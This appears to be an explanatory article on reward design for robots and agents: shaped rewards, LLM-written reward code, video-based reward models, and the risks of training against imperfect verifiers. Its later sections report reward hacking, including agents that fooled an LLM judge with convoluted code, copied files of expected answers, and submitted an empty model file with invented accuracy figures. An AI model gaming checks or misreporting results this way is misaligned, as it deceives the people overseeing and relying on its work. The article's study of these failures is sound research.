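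If the designers of the Lego reward had used 0.25 as the potential of a held brick, the arm would have earned 0.25 once for picking it up and nothing more for holding it, and it would have lost 0.25 whenever it let go. The beginner in the example above would then do better to try stacking, even at a 10% success rate. The flipped brick would also have been less of a problem, because the arm would have earned a single reward for flipping it and lost that reward later.

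The guarantee concerns only the best policy, however, and doesn't ensure that the robot will find it quickly. Any fault in the original reward also remains. The potential depends on the state, so computing it requires measuring where the bricks are. The simulator supplied these positions, but Popov and colleagues noted that measuring them on a real table would need extra equipment.

### Resets, wear and danger

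The two door-opening arms always faced the door in the same position, because nothing could move the door automatically between attempts. Bins are much easier to reset, since a dropped object lands somewhere new and can be grasped again. *MT-Opt* also chained tasks, so a robot that had just lifted an object could then practise placing it.

These arrangements kept each attempt in *QT-Opt* to about five seconds of robot time. If clearing a table took five minutes and laying it again took another five, the same 580,000 attempts would take one robot 11 years of continuous operation. Repairs to its gripper and motors would add to that time, and replacing broken cups would add to the cost.

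Exploration is also dangerous, because an untrained policy makes movements that a person would avoid. In the door-opening experiments, the researchers slowed the arms and set tight limits on the joints. These precautions and more distant targets reduced performance on a separate reaching task, so the researchers counted a reach as successful within 10 cm of the target, instead of the 5 cm required in simulation. The *QT-Opt* arms had strict boundaries to keep them from hitting the bins. Some small objects rolled into corners beyond those boundaries, where no policy could have picked them up.

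Reusing data from old trials can reduce the number of new ones needed. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that QT-Opt reached 86% success from stored data alone, and that another 28,000 grasps raised this to 96%. Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar approach to stacking. Their real robots learned from camera images by repeatedly reusing data from earlier attempts, including poor ones, without a simulator or human demonstrations.

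The other way is to practise in simulation, where resetting the scene takes almost no effort and mistakes don't damage real objects. Simulation also makes rewards easier to write, because a program can read the exact position of every object.

### Rewards written as code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used simulation to automate the trial and error by which specialists usually design rewards. The system works in a loop:

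1. The language model GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines its variables. It writes 16 reward programs.
2. The system trains a policy with each program that runs, then scores the policy with a separate measure of success.
3. It takes the best program and records how each part of the reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 receives this record and writes 16 revised programs.

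One reward program was for turning an object in a robot hand. Its first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. One revision replaced this with a term that grew as the fingers came closer, and another penalized spinning the object too fast.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka had an advantage because its search selected reward programs using the same measure of success that decided the comparison. However, the researchers kept training settings that earlier work had tuned for the human rewards.

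Eureka's search would be impractical on real hardware. It could try up to 400 reward programs per task, over five searches of five rounds each. If each program needed 2.5 hours of practice, as long as the two arms took to learn to open a door, trying them all would take about six weeks nonstop. Eureka also needs someone to supply the measure of success, which is most of the problem for a new task in a real kitchen.

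Ma, Liang and colleagues followed it with *DrEureka* (2024), in which the language model also chose how much to vary physical properties such as friction during simulated training. This variation prepares a policy for a real robot whose exact properties nobody knows. In one demonstration, a four-legged robot walked on a yoga ball. The reward written by the language model was used only in simulated training, so the real robot didn't have to compute it while balancing.

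*ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, lets a person change the robot's goal in ordinary language instead of using a fixed measure of success. The person watches a simulated robot and says, for example, that the red cube should go at the bottom. One model interprets the request using images of the last attempt and earlier requests, then divides the task into stages. Another model turns the stages into reward code. The system trains a policy with each of several versions of the code, and the person picks a favourite.

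Across 116 requests, the policies had an average success rate of 87%, and people were more satisfied than before in 86% of cases. But the success rate came from the generated code's own test, and only 66% of the policies people chose had the highest success rate among the options. One person asked the robot to push a ball to a spot beside a bin instead of picking it up. The policies with the highest success rates picked the ball up anyway, and the person preferred one that pushed the ball weakly and never reached the spot.

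Srivastava and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to a real arm. Software estimated the positions of the cubes from a single colour image and filled in the variables the policy needed. Across four sequences of two requests each, the arm succeeded on average in 72.5% of attempts at the first request and 80% at the second. Training in simulation spared the arm thousands of practice attempts, but the set-up depended on software that could locate a few solid cubes.

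*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that rewards with direct access to the state work best in simulators and rooms fitted with sensors. Elsewhere, the necessary variables are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable. A language model could easily write a kitchen reward that subtracts a point whenever `cup.cracked` is true, but the reward would work only if something in the kitchen could detect the crack.

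## Reward models that watch robot video

The success classifier in *MT-Opt* needed about 5,000 labelled images for every task, which is far too many for a robot that has to do many different household tasks. Several research groups are now building models that can score any task from a video and a written instruction. Given camera footage and the words "put the cup in the dishwasher", such a model returns a number that can serve as the reward in training. For a new task, the user only has to write a new instruction.

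Most of these models start from a general vision-language model, which can already recognise a cup and a dishwasher. Further training on robot recordings is supposed to teach it how a half-finished task differs from a finished one, but public robot recordings mostly show successes.

### What the model outputs

Reward models differ in the kind of number they produce. The scores below are invented, for a robot that has just lifted a cup off the table:

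| Output | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Progress score for each frame | 0.4 | The instruction doesn't determine how much of the task lifting the cup is worth |
| Change between two frames | +0.1 since the last frame | Small errors add up |
| Ranking of two attempts | Better than an attempt that never touched the cup | Training needs a number, so somebody has to convert the ranking |
| Grade at the end of the attempt | 2 out of 5, if the robot stops here | The robot gets no information about which movement went wrong |

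If a model overestimates every change by 0.01, its total will be 0.5 too high after 50 comparisons. Robo-Dopamine, which estimates changes between frames, reduces ambiguity by also using a picture of the finished task as input. SARM goes further by relying on stages that people have marked out for one task, which makes it less general.

Two other systems use a general model with no robot training. TOPReward prompts the model to judge whether the video shows the task being completed, and uses the log-probability of the answer "true" as the reward. GVL gives the model a video's frames in shuffled order and prompts it to estimate the task progress in each frame.

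In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of end-of-attempt score on three simulated tasks. They trained reward models to predict success or failure, progress from 0 to 1, or progress on a five-level scale. Robots trained with either progress score learned nearly as fast as with the simulator's true reward, while those trained with the success-or-failure score learned much more slowly. They chose the five-level score because people find it easier to apply consistently.

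### Using the clock as a label

Training a model to score every frame requires a target score for each one, and labelling millions of frames by hand would be expensive. The usual shortcut is to label frame t of a successful T-frame video as t/T. In a 100-frame video, frame 30 gets 0.3 and the last frame gets 1.

ReWiND, a 2025 reward model, combines these labels with synthetic failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, give its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as the average over many videos of:

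Σₜ [(rₜ − t/T)² + (rₜ⁻)²]

Here rₜ is the model's score for frame t of a successful video, and rₜ⁻ is its score for frame t of an altered video that stands in for a failure. The loss is lowest when the score equals the fraction of the video elapsed in successful videos and stays at zero in altered ones. A score of 0.5 at frame 30 of 100 in a successful video adds 0.04 to the loss, while the same score in an altered video adds 0.25. ReWiND also plays parts of recordings backwards, so that the robot seems to carry the cup back to the table, and lowers the labels as the video rewinds. Real accidents rarely look like this, because a dropped cup falls in a fraction of a second and the gripper doesn't guide it down.

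The clock is a reasonable guide when a skilled person steers the robot smoothly from start to finish. It works badly for a clumsier success, such as this invented 100-second attempt to load one cup:

| Seconds | What happens | Clock label | Sensible progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | The arm searches for the cup | Rises from 0 to 0.2 | Stays near 0 |
| 20–40 | The robot carries the cup to the rack | Rises to 0.4 | Rises to 0.8 |
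| 40–50 | The cup slips and lands back on the table | Rises to 0.5 | Falls to about 0.1 |
| 50–70 | The robot waits for a person to move | Rises to 0.7 | Stays at 0.1 |
| 70–100 | The robot tries again and succeeds | Rises to 1 | Rises to 1 |

If the robot receives reward for each rise in the score, as in the shaping method from the previous section, these labels would give it 0.1 for dropping the cup and 0.2 for standing still. They also conflict with labels from other videos. The frame with the cup just above the rack gets 0.4 here, but might get 0.8 in a smooth recording. A model trained on both with squared error would learn to predict a value in between.

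Using t/T doesn't work for a failed attempt, because the last frame would get a 1, as if the robot had finished the task. Developers who label frames by elapsed time therefore have to leave failures out or label them some other way.

### A test that a clock can pass

A popular way to evaluate progress models has the same weakness. Value-order correlation measures how closely a model's scores follow the order of the frames:

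VOC = correlation between (1, 2, …, T) and (r₁, r₂, …, r_T)

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and researchers usually compute it on videos of successful attempts. A program that ignored the images and output only the fraction of the video that had passed would get a perfect correlation of 1. On a five-frame video, for example, its scores would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It would also give a final score of 1 to a robot that did nothing. An accurate model's correlation would be below 1 on the dropped-cup video, because its scores would fall when the cup fell.

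GVL shuffles the frames, which makes this trick harder because a frame's position no longer shows when it occurred. But a high correlation on successful videos still doesn't show that a model can recognise failure, which has to be tested on failed attempts.

### RoboReward

Lee's team took most of its data from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. They kept up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in the collection and gave them all the top grade of 5. They then added attempts, including real failures, from RoboArena, where people set tasks for competing robot policies and score the results.

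To get more failures, they paired some successful recordings with new instructions and cut others short while keeping the original instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot deserves only partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf", and none for "clean the pot on the stove". AI models wrote the new instructions and assigned grades from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then rejected examples whose grades didn't fit.

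The researchers trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 examples. They compared these with 20 other models on 2,831 test examples that a person had checked. The table gives the average error in grades for some of the models. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

| Model | Whole test | RoboArena attempts only |
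|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The RoboArena column is probably the better guide, because people scored real attempts there. GPT-5 mini had an advantage on the rest of the test because it had helped choose which synthetic examples to keep, and the person who checked them could read its explanation. RoboReward had also trained on failures made in the same way as those examples, and its lead over the original Qwen model is much smaller on RoboArena.

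Lee and colleagues also trained the smaller model without the synthetic failures. Its error on the whole test rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena stayed at about 0.80. They concluded that the synthetic failures help the model generalise to more robots and scenes. That may be right, but another, simpler explanation is that the synthetic failures mainly taught the model to recognise other synthetic failures.

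The more direct test was to train a real robot. An arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations, then practised two tasks that RoboReward had not encountered in training. In one condition, a person gave a reward of 1 for each success. Each figure comes from 20 trials after training:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
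| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward produced large improvements on both tasks, though a person's rewards worked better. On the drawer task, the gap was only two trials out of 20. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, made some basic mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 when the drawer was still closed and 2 when the robot had opened it. It also gave full marks when the monkey was hovering above the towel.

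### Robometer

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used real failures without giving each frame a score. It may be hard to decide whether a robot that dropped a cup halfway made 20% or 40% progress, but its attempt was clearly worse than a successful one. Robometer therefore learns from comparisons between attempts as well as from clock labels.

The training data contains more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with human videos and simulations. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

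L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success

The progress loss uses t/T as its target for expert demonstrations. The preference loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct ranking of two videos. This loss is about 0.1 when q is 0.9 and about 0.7 when the model is guessing (q = 0.5). The success loss trains the model to identify the frame where the task is complete.

Each pair contrasts a success with a failure at the same task, the right task with a different one, or a normal video with a partly reversed copy. The system reduces every video to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

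For testing, the researchers collected 976 new recordings at three institutions. They measured value-order correlation and Kendall's tau. Tau shows how well a model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and about 0 if the model guesses at random.

| Model | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
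| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robo-Dopamine, without a goal picture | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.64 means the model orders 82% of pairs correctly. Robo-Dopamine might have done better with the picture it was designed to use.

The training variants show that value-order correlation is a poor measure of how well a model handles failures. A version of Robometer trained only on clock labels had a correlation of 0.93, almost the same as the full model's, but a tau of just 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed recordings raised tau to 0.54, and adding the failed recordings raised it to 0.64.

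Robometer also did well as a reward on a real robot. In about 45 minutes of practice, an arm's success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% with RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then covering it, Robometer raised the rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward produced no improvement. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. They didn't compare either model with rewards from a person, so it isn't clear how much room for improvement was left.

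### Collisions, spills and missing failures

Tian's team used RoboArena recordings to test whether the reward models ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine agree with people about which of two real attempts is better. Chance agreement is 50%. On picking up and placing objects, the models put 72–77% of pairs in the same order as the human scores. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and to 52–62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

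The models also rewarded accidents. In one video, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high scores. In another, a robot poured nuts onto a plate and spilled some over the edge, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In both cases the robot was getting closer to the stated goal, so progress was a poor measure of how well it did the job.

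The exact percentages may partly reflect how the team scored each video. They added up the scores from all its frames, so a slow attempt could get a higher total than a quick one. This doesn't explain the results for collisions and spills, however, because the scores stayed high at the moment things went wrong.

Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failure data. A language model can generate thousands of bad answers quickly and for little money, but a robot has to act out every failure in real time and may break something. Developers also tend to discard failures when they publish datasets, because behaviour cloning needs good examples to copy. The researchers accept that it also matters that cameras can't measure force or touch, but point out that people can judge these attempts without such measurements.

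To test their explanation, they gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, but not on the hardest ones. Accuracy on pouring and tool use improved only when the prompt also included a reward for each frame of the failed video, and then by about 10%.

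The researchers labelled those frames with GVL itself instead of by hand. They ran it ten times on a pair of attempts, kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had, and used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. The method still needs a recorded failure and a human judgment for each task, which is a lot to ask of an ordinary user.

### Making failures in a simulator

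Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, generated failures in simulation, where they don't damage real objects. Their system divides a task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then disrupts one of these steps. It can turn off collision avoidance, shift the point where the gripper closes, or twist the arm until the object falls. The simulator records when the failure happens, so the system can make the labels rise until that moment and fall afterwards.

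The full dataset has about 27,000 recordings, including some of real robots. The trained model's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained without the failed recordings had an average error of 0.131.

This shows that training on failures helps a model predict falling progress. It is weaker evidence that the model agrees with people, because the test labels came from Fang and colleagues' own rules, which a model trained only on successes had little chance to learn. The full model was also much less accurate on DROID, the real-robot part of the test, where its error was 0.259.

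In a small test on a real robot arm, adding DenseReward to the usual signal for task completion raised the number of successes in ten trials from six to eight at stacking cups and from four to seven at putting a ball in a basket.

Even in this dataset, only 255 of the roughly 12,500 recordings made in the team's own simulator show a robot recovering from a mistake. A household robot will need to recover often, and a reward model that can't recognise a recovery may give it no incentive to try again.

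### Delay and memory

A model can score a single frame quickly, but the frame may not contain enough information, as with the closed dishwasher. In their July 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues say that longer video provides better evidence but makes the model harder to use while the robot is working.

A reward model runs faster on a few frames than on a full video, but those frames can miss important events. Robometer's eight frames are enough for a short task, but over four minutes they would be about 34 seconds apart, so a cup could fall and roll under the table between two of them. DenseReward uses even fewer frames. Its error was lowest with the current frame and two earlier ones, and adding a third earlier frame raised the error slightly.

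*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced REMORA, a model that carries a small memory from frame to frame. Each new image updates the memory, and the model then estimates progress from the image and the updated memory. The memory helps when different stages of a task look alike.

REMORA also avoids averaging conflicting estimates of progress. If an image is equally likely to come from near the start of a task, at 0.1, or near the end, at 0.9, the average is 0.5, which is wrong in either case. REMORA keeps both possibilities and chooses the one closest to its previous estimate. In tests on parcel handling and medicine-bottle scanning, it tracked progress more accurately than SARM. But it is designed for specific, familiar tasks, and its training requires the stages to be marked in advance.

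### Learning from errors and recoveries

REMORA's training data includes 3,156 recordings in which people marked the stages of the task and the frames where something went wrong. During an error, the label falls by β per frame:

β = min(α, v/L)

Here α is how fast the label was rising before the error, v is the value it had reached, and L is the length of the error in frames. If the label had been rising by 0.01 per frame and had reached 0.4, a 20-frame error would lower it to 0.2. The label then climbs towards the normal value for the end of that stage.

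This is better than a label that keeps rising, but the rule can badly understate an accident. The label can't fall faster than it rose, so dropping a bottle over five frames would lower the label by only 0.05, even if the robot had to start again. All the recordings also end in success, so the model isn't trained on mistakes that the robot never fixed.

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, also published in October, avoid choosing a number for the mistake. Annotators mark what happened, such as a drop followed by a recovery, and training requires only that progress be lower during the setback than before or after it. For each frame of the setback, the loss is:

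max(p − min(p_before, p_after) + m, 0)²

Here p is the predicted progress for that frame, p_before and p_after are the predictions before the drop and after the recovery, and m is the minimum gap the designers want. If p_before is 0.6, p_after is 0.7 and m is 0.1, a prediction of 0.65 during the drop adds 0.0225 to the loss, while a prediction of 0.5 or less adds nothing.

These comparisons can't fully replace clock labels. A version fine-tuned only on the comparisons put more of the drops in the right order, but its scores barely changed over a video, so they were almost useless as a reward. Successful recordings teach the model the scale from 0 to 1, and the marked errors teach it to lower the score when something goes wrong.

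On four long simulated tasks, this combination had an average success rate of 36.7% over training, compared with 19.6% for clock labels alone. Clock labels plus comparisons of whole attempts, the kind of information Robometer uses, had 19.4%. This is compatible with Robometer's better rankings, because an attempt that is worse overall can still contain several useful movements, which a comparison of whole attempts doesn't identify.

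The team also trained real robots for 30 minutes on six tasks. They first adapted Event2Reward and Robometer to each task with ten recordings, then combined each model's scores with a reward for success:

| Reward | Inserting plugs and parts | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Success plus Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Success plus Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

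During this adaptation, people spent about a minute per task marking the errors. However, the model had already been trained on a large annotated collection, which required people to inspect roughly 100,000 raw recordings. The results are averages over three training runs per task, so they are stronger evidence than most real-robot comparisons in this field, though they come from short tabletop tasks.

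In November, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, addressed the missing scale in a different way. The user supplies several frames from one demonstration and says how much progress each represents. A new image then gets a weighted average:

p = Σᵢ πᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the progress the user assigned to reference frame i, and πᵢ is the weight the model gives that frame. If an image falls halfway between "cup in gripper", at 0.3, and "cup above rack", at 0.7, its score is 0.5. The user can change the scale without retraining the model.

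Yuheng was trained on 16,321 recordings labeled by the state of the task instead of elapsed time. On the team's own test, which includes failed and unfinished attempts, its larger version beat Robometer and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But it scores each new frame without using the earlier part of the attempt, so its score can't reflect whether the cup went into the dishwasher before the door closed.

### Withholding reward when the model is unsure

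Wrong scores from a reward model can make a robot learn less well than it would without them. In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to pass an object from one hand to the other. After 90 practice attempts, the robot succeeded in 14 of 30 trials when trained with a simple reward for success, but in only five when trained with Robometer's reward. Robometer had helped on average in Nie's experiments, but it had first been adapted to each task.

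Their own model, RARM, compares short clips of the robot's attempt with clips from one successful demonstration. It gives a reward only when it finds a close enough match further along in the demonstration than any the robot has reached before. With this reward, the robot succeeded at the handover in 23 of 30 trials. On folding clothes, it succeeded in 25, compared with nine when using Robometer and seven when using the simple success reward.

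The researchers also compared a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth, processing every model's scores in the same way. GVL gave the failed attempt 97% as much reward as the successful one, Robometer gave it 88%, Robo-Dopamine 84% and RARM 50%. When the researchers removed the requirement for a close match, RARM gave the failure almost twice as much reward as the success. This is only one pair of videos, but it shows how much the result can depend on ignoring doubtful matches.

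The same caution can leave good work unrewarded. A robot that finds a better way to fold a shirt may earn nothing because its method doesn't match the demonstration. Repetitive tasks are also difficult, because the same movement can belong to several stages. RARM never subtracts reward, so a robot that carries a cup to the rack and then drops it keeps the reward it earned before the drop.

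## Training against an imperfect reward

A verifier that judges 95% of recorded attempts correctly can still ruin a training run, because that figure covers only the recorded attempts and training changes what the agent does. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, including behaviour that the verifier rewards by mistake.

### How a rare shortcut takes over

Suppose an agent is learning to book flights, and a verifier checks the last screenshot. In 95% of attempts the agent tries to book the flight, and it succeeds in 30% of those. In the other 5% it opens the confirmation page of an old booking instead. The verifier correctly judges every attempt to book but passes this shortcut 90% of the time.

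After each round, training multiplies the share of each behaviour by its average reward and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If s is the shortcut's share, then:

s_new = 0.9s / [0.9s + 0.3(1 − s)]

The odds of the shortcut, meaning its share divided by the honest share, triple every round because 0.9 is three times 0.3.

| | Shortcut's share | Average reward | Flights actually booked | Correct verdicts |
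|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 0.33 | 29% | 96% |
| After round 1 | 14% | 0.38 | 26% | 88% |
| After round 2 | 32% | 0.49 | 20% | 71% |
| After round 3 | 59% | 0.65 | 12% | 47% |

The reward has nearly doubled while the number of tickets has more than halved, so someone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

In real training, honest work usually improves too, and if it came to succeed 90% of the time, the shortcut would lose its advantage. A shortcut that the agent never tries can't spread, since three times zero is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the agent can find the error and reproduce it. Random errors mostly just slow learning down, because an agent can't learn to trigger them. Shi and colleagues saw this kind of error when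 they gave their judge three identical copies of one output and got scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) has a formula for the simplest case, in which every answer is either good or bad. The share of bad answers, p, changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass. Bad answers die out whenever J is above zero. In the flight example J starts at 0.94, because all the successes pass and only 6% of the failures do, yet the agent still gets worse. The formula assumes that training can favour good answers directly. In the example, training can only choose between two ways of working, and all the verifier's mistakes favour one of them.

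Many verifier errors turn out to be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on 250 tasks with automated tests and tracked how often the tests passed wrong answers. It found no sign that these errors became more common during training, and in one family they became slightly rarer. Repairing the tests for 18 of the tasks would remove about half of the errors.

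### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe whatever path training takes. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's average return under a given reward. Switching from π to π′ would raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

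In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It sometimes ranks one of two equally good outcomes above the other, but it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one.

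The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy and is worth 1, so the proxy gives the worse policy the higher score. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem shows that if the robot may choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. The same is true even among only the policies that the proxy rates as nearly optimal. But if the designer allows only a finite list of policies that differ in what they do, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward.

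The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. They also set a very demanding standard, since a proxy counts as hackable even if the two policies it ranks in the wrong order are both useless, or if training would never reach either of them. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more practical definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses it. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the agent before training. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The flight verifier is hackable by this definition. Its rewards have a correlation of about 0.9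 with real success on the first round's attempts, but an agent that always takes the shortcut books no flights.

Reward models learned from data have the same weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after training. Suppose a reward model scores 999 out of 1,000 kitchen recordings perfectly, but gives full marks to the one in which the robot hides a cup behind a jug. Its average error is 0.1%, yet a robot can earn full reward by hiding the cup every time and never loading the dishwasher. The low error would be better evidence that the reward model works if many of the recordings showed hidden cups, but the people collecting the data would have to anticipate that behavior.

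### Boats, text and phone apps

OpenAI's boat-racing agent is the classic example of training against an imperfect reward. OpenAI had assumed that the game's score would reflect how well the agent raced, so it put the game in an internal benchmark. The agent earned a high score by circling a lagoon to collect points, while repeatedly catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way round the course.

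Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and optimised language models against a proxy trained on its labels. They then compared the gold score with how far each policy had moved from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence:

K = Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

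Here π₀(x) is the probability of output x before training and π(x) is the probability afterwards. For the two behaviours in the flight example, K is about 0.05 after one round and 1.1 after three. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result as a gold score that first rises in proportion to √K and then declines. Doubling the early gain therefore takes four times as much divergence, and training past the peak makes the policy worse. Larger policies started out better and gained less from the optimisation, but over-optimised by about the same amount. These experiments used text and an artificial judge, so they are weak evidence of where the peak would be for a robot.

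*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which agents operate phone-style apps such as email, calendars and shopping. Its verifier compares each change an agent makes with a reference solution, checking details such as email addresses exactly and using a language model to judge free text. When the team used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit search tasks, where the verifier checked only the final answer. The agent filled its answers with increasingly complicated strings of code, and this complexity led the language model to pass them wrongly. The hacking stopped after the team added a general check on the style of the answer.

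The published verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts, and 99% of its passes were right. A test like this can catch the code trick only if an agent uses it in one of the recorded attempts.

Scale AI found a cruder exploit in its office tasks. An agent that had to write two reports on financial risk skipped the analysis, opened the file of expected answers with a text-extraction tool, and copied the answers word for word. The reports passed. Shi and colleagues describe this as a single incident and don't report what further training on the reward would have done, but the copied reports would have earned full marks every time.

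### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

To measure the problem on a robot, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, the reward model that learns partly by comparing attempts. For comparison, they also trained it with the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

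| Reward used in training | Simulation: task done | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: task done | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with Robometer as the reward model made the arm better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. RoboReward, the other leading reward model, had the same effect in simulation. All the training took place in simulation, so the real-arm results show that the behavior carries over to hardware, but they don't show how fast a real robot would learn it.

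Two common checks would have missed this. The first is whether the success rate rises, and it did. The second is whether the reward model can distinguish success from failure. Given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

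The reweighting in the flight example also explains the drawer example. Many training methods maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When β is large enough that training changes the policy only slightly, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

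Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. If every attempt got the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%, while low-scoring failures would become less common. Wrong-drawer attempts can increase even when Robometer scores them below successes, as long as it scores them well above attempts in which the robot does almost nothing.

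Designers can therefore test a reward model before training against it. They run the starting policy only a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and compare the reward model's average score for each kind of failure with its average for the attempts that failure could replace. Luo and colleagues made seven such predictions before training and two afterwards, and all nine were right. In one stacking task, the test predicted that wrong-cube stacks would become more common in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised their rate from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The test covers only failures that designers name in advance, so checking whether a robot will choose the wrong drawer won't show whether it will scratch the right one.

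### Models with heavy reinforcement learning

An agent that learns to exploit one reward might keep doing so when it gets a different task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 language models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching a server's logs, in a command-line sandbox with weaknesses that are common in real test set-ups. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log file, but it found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to submit a trained model. It read the checking program, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

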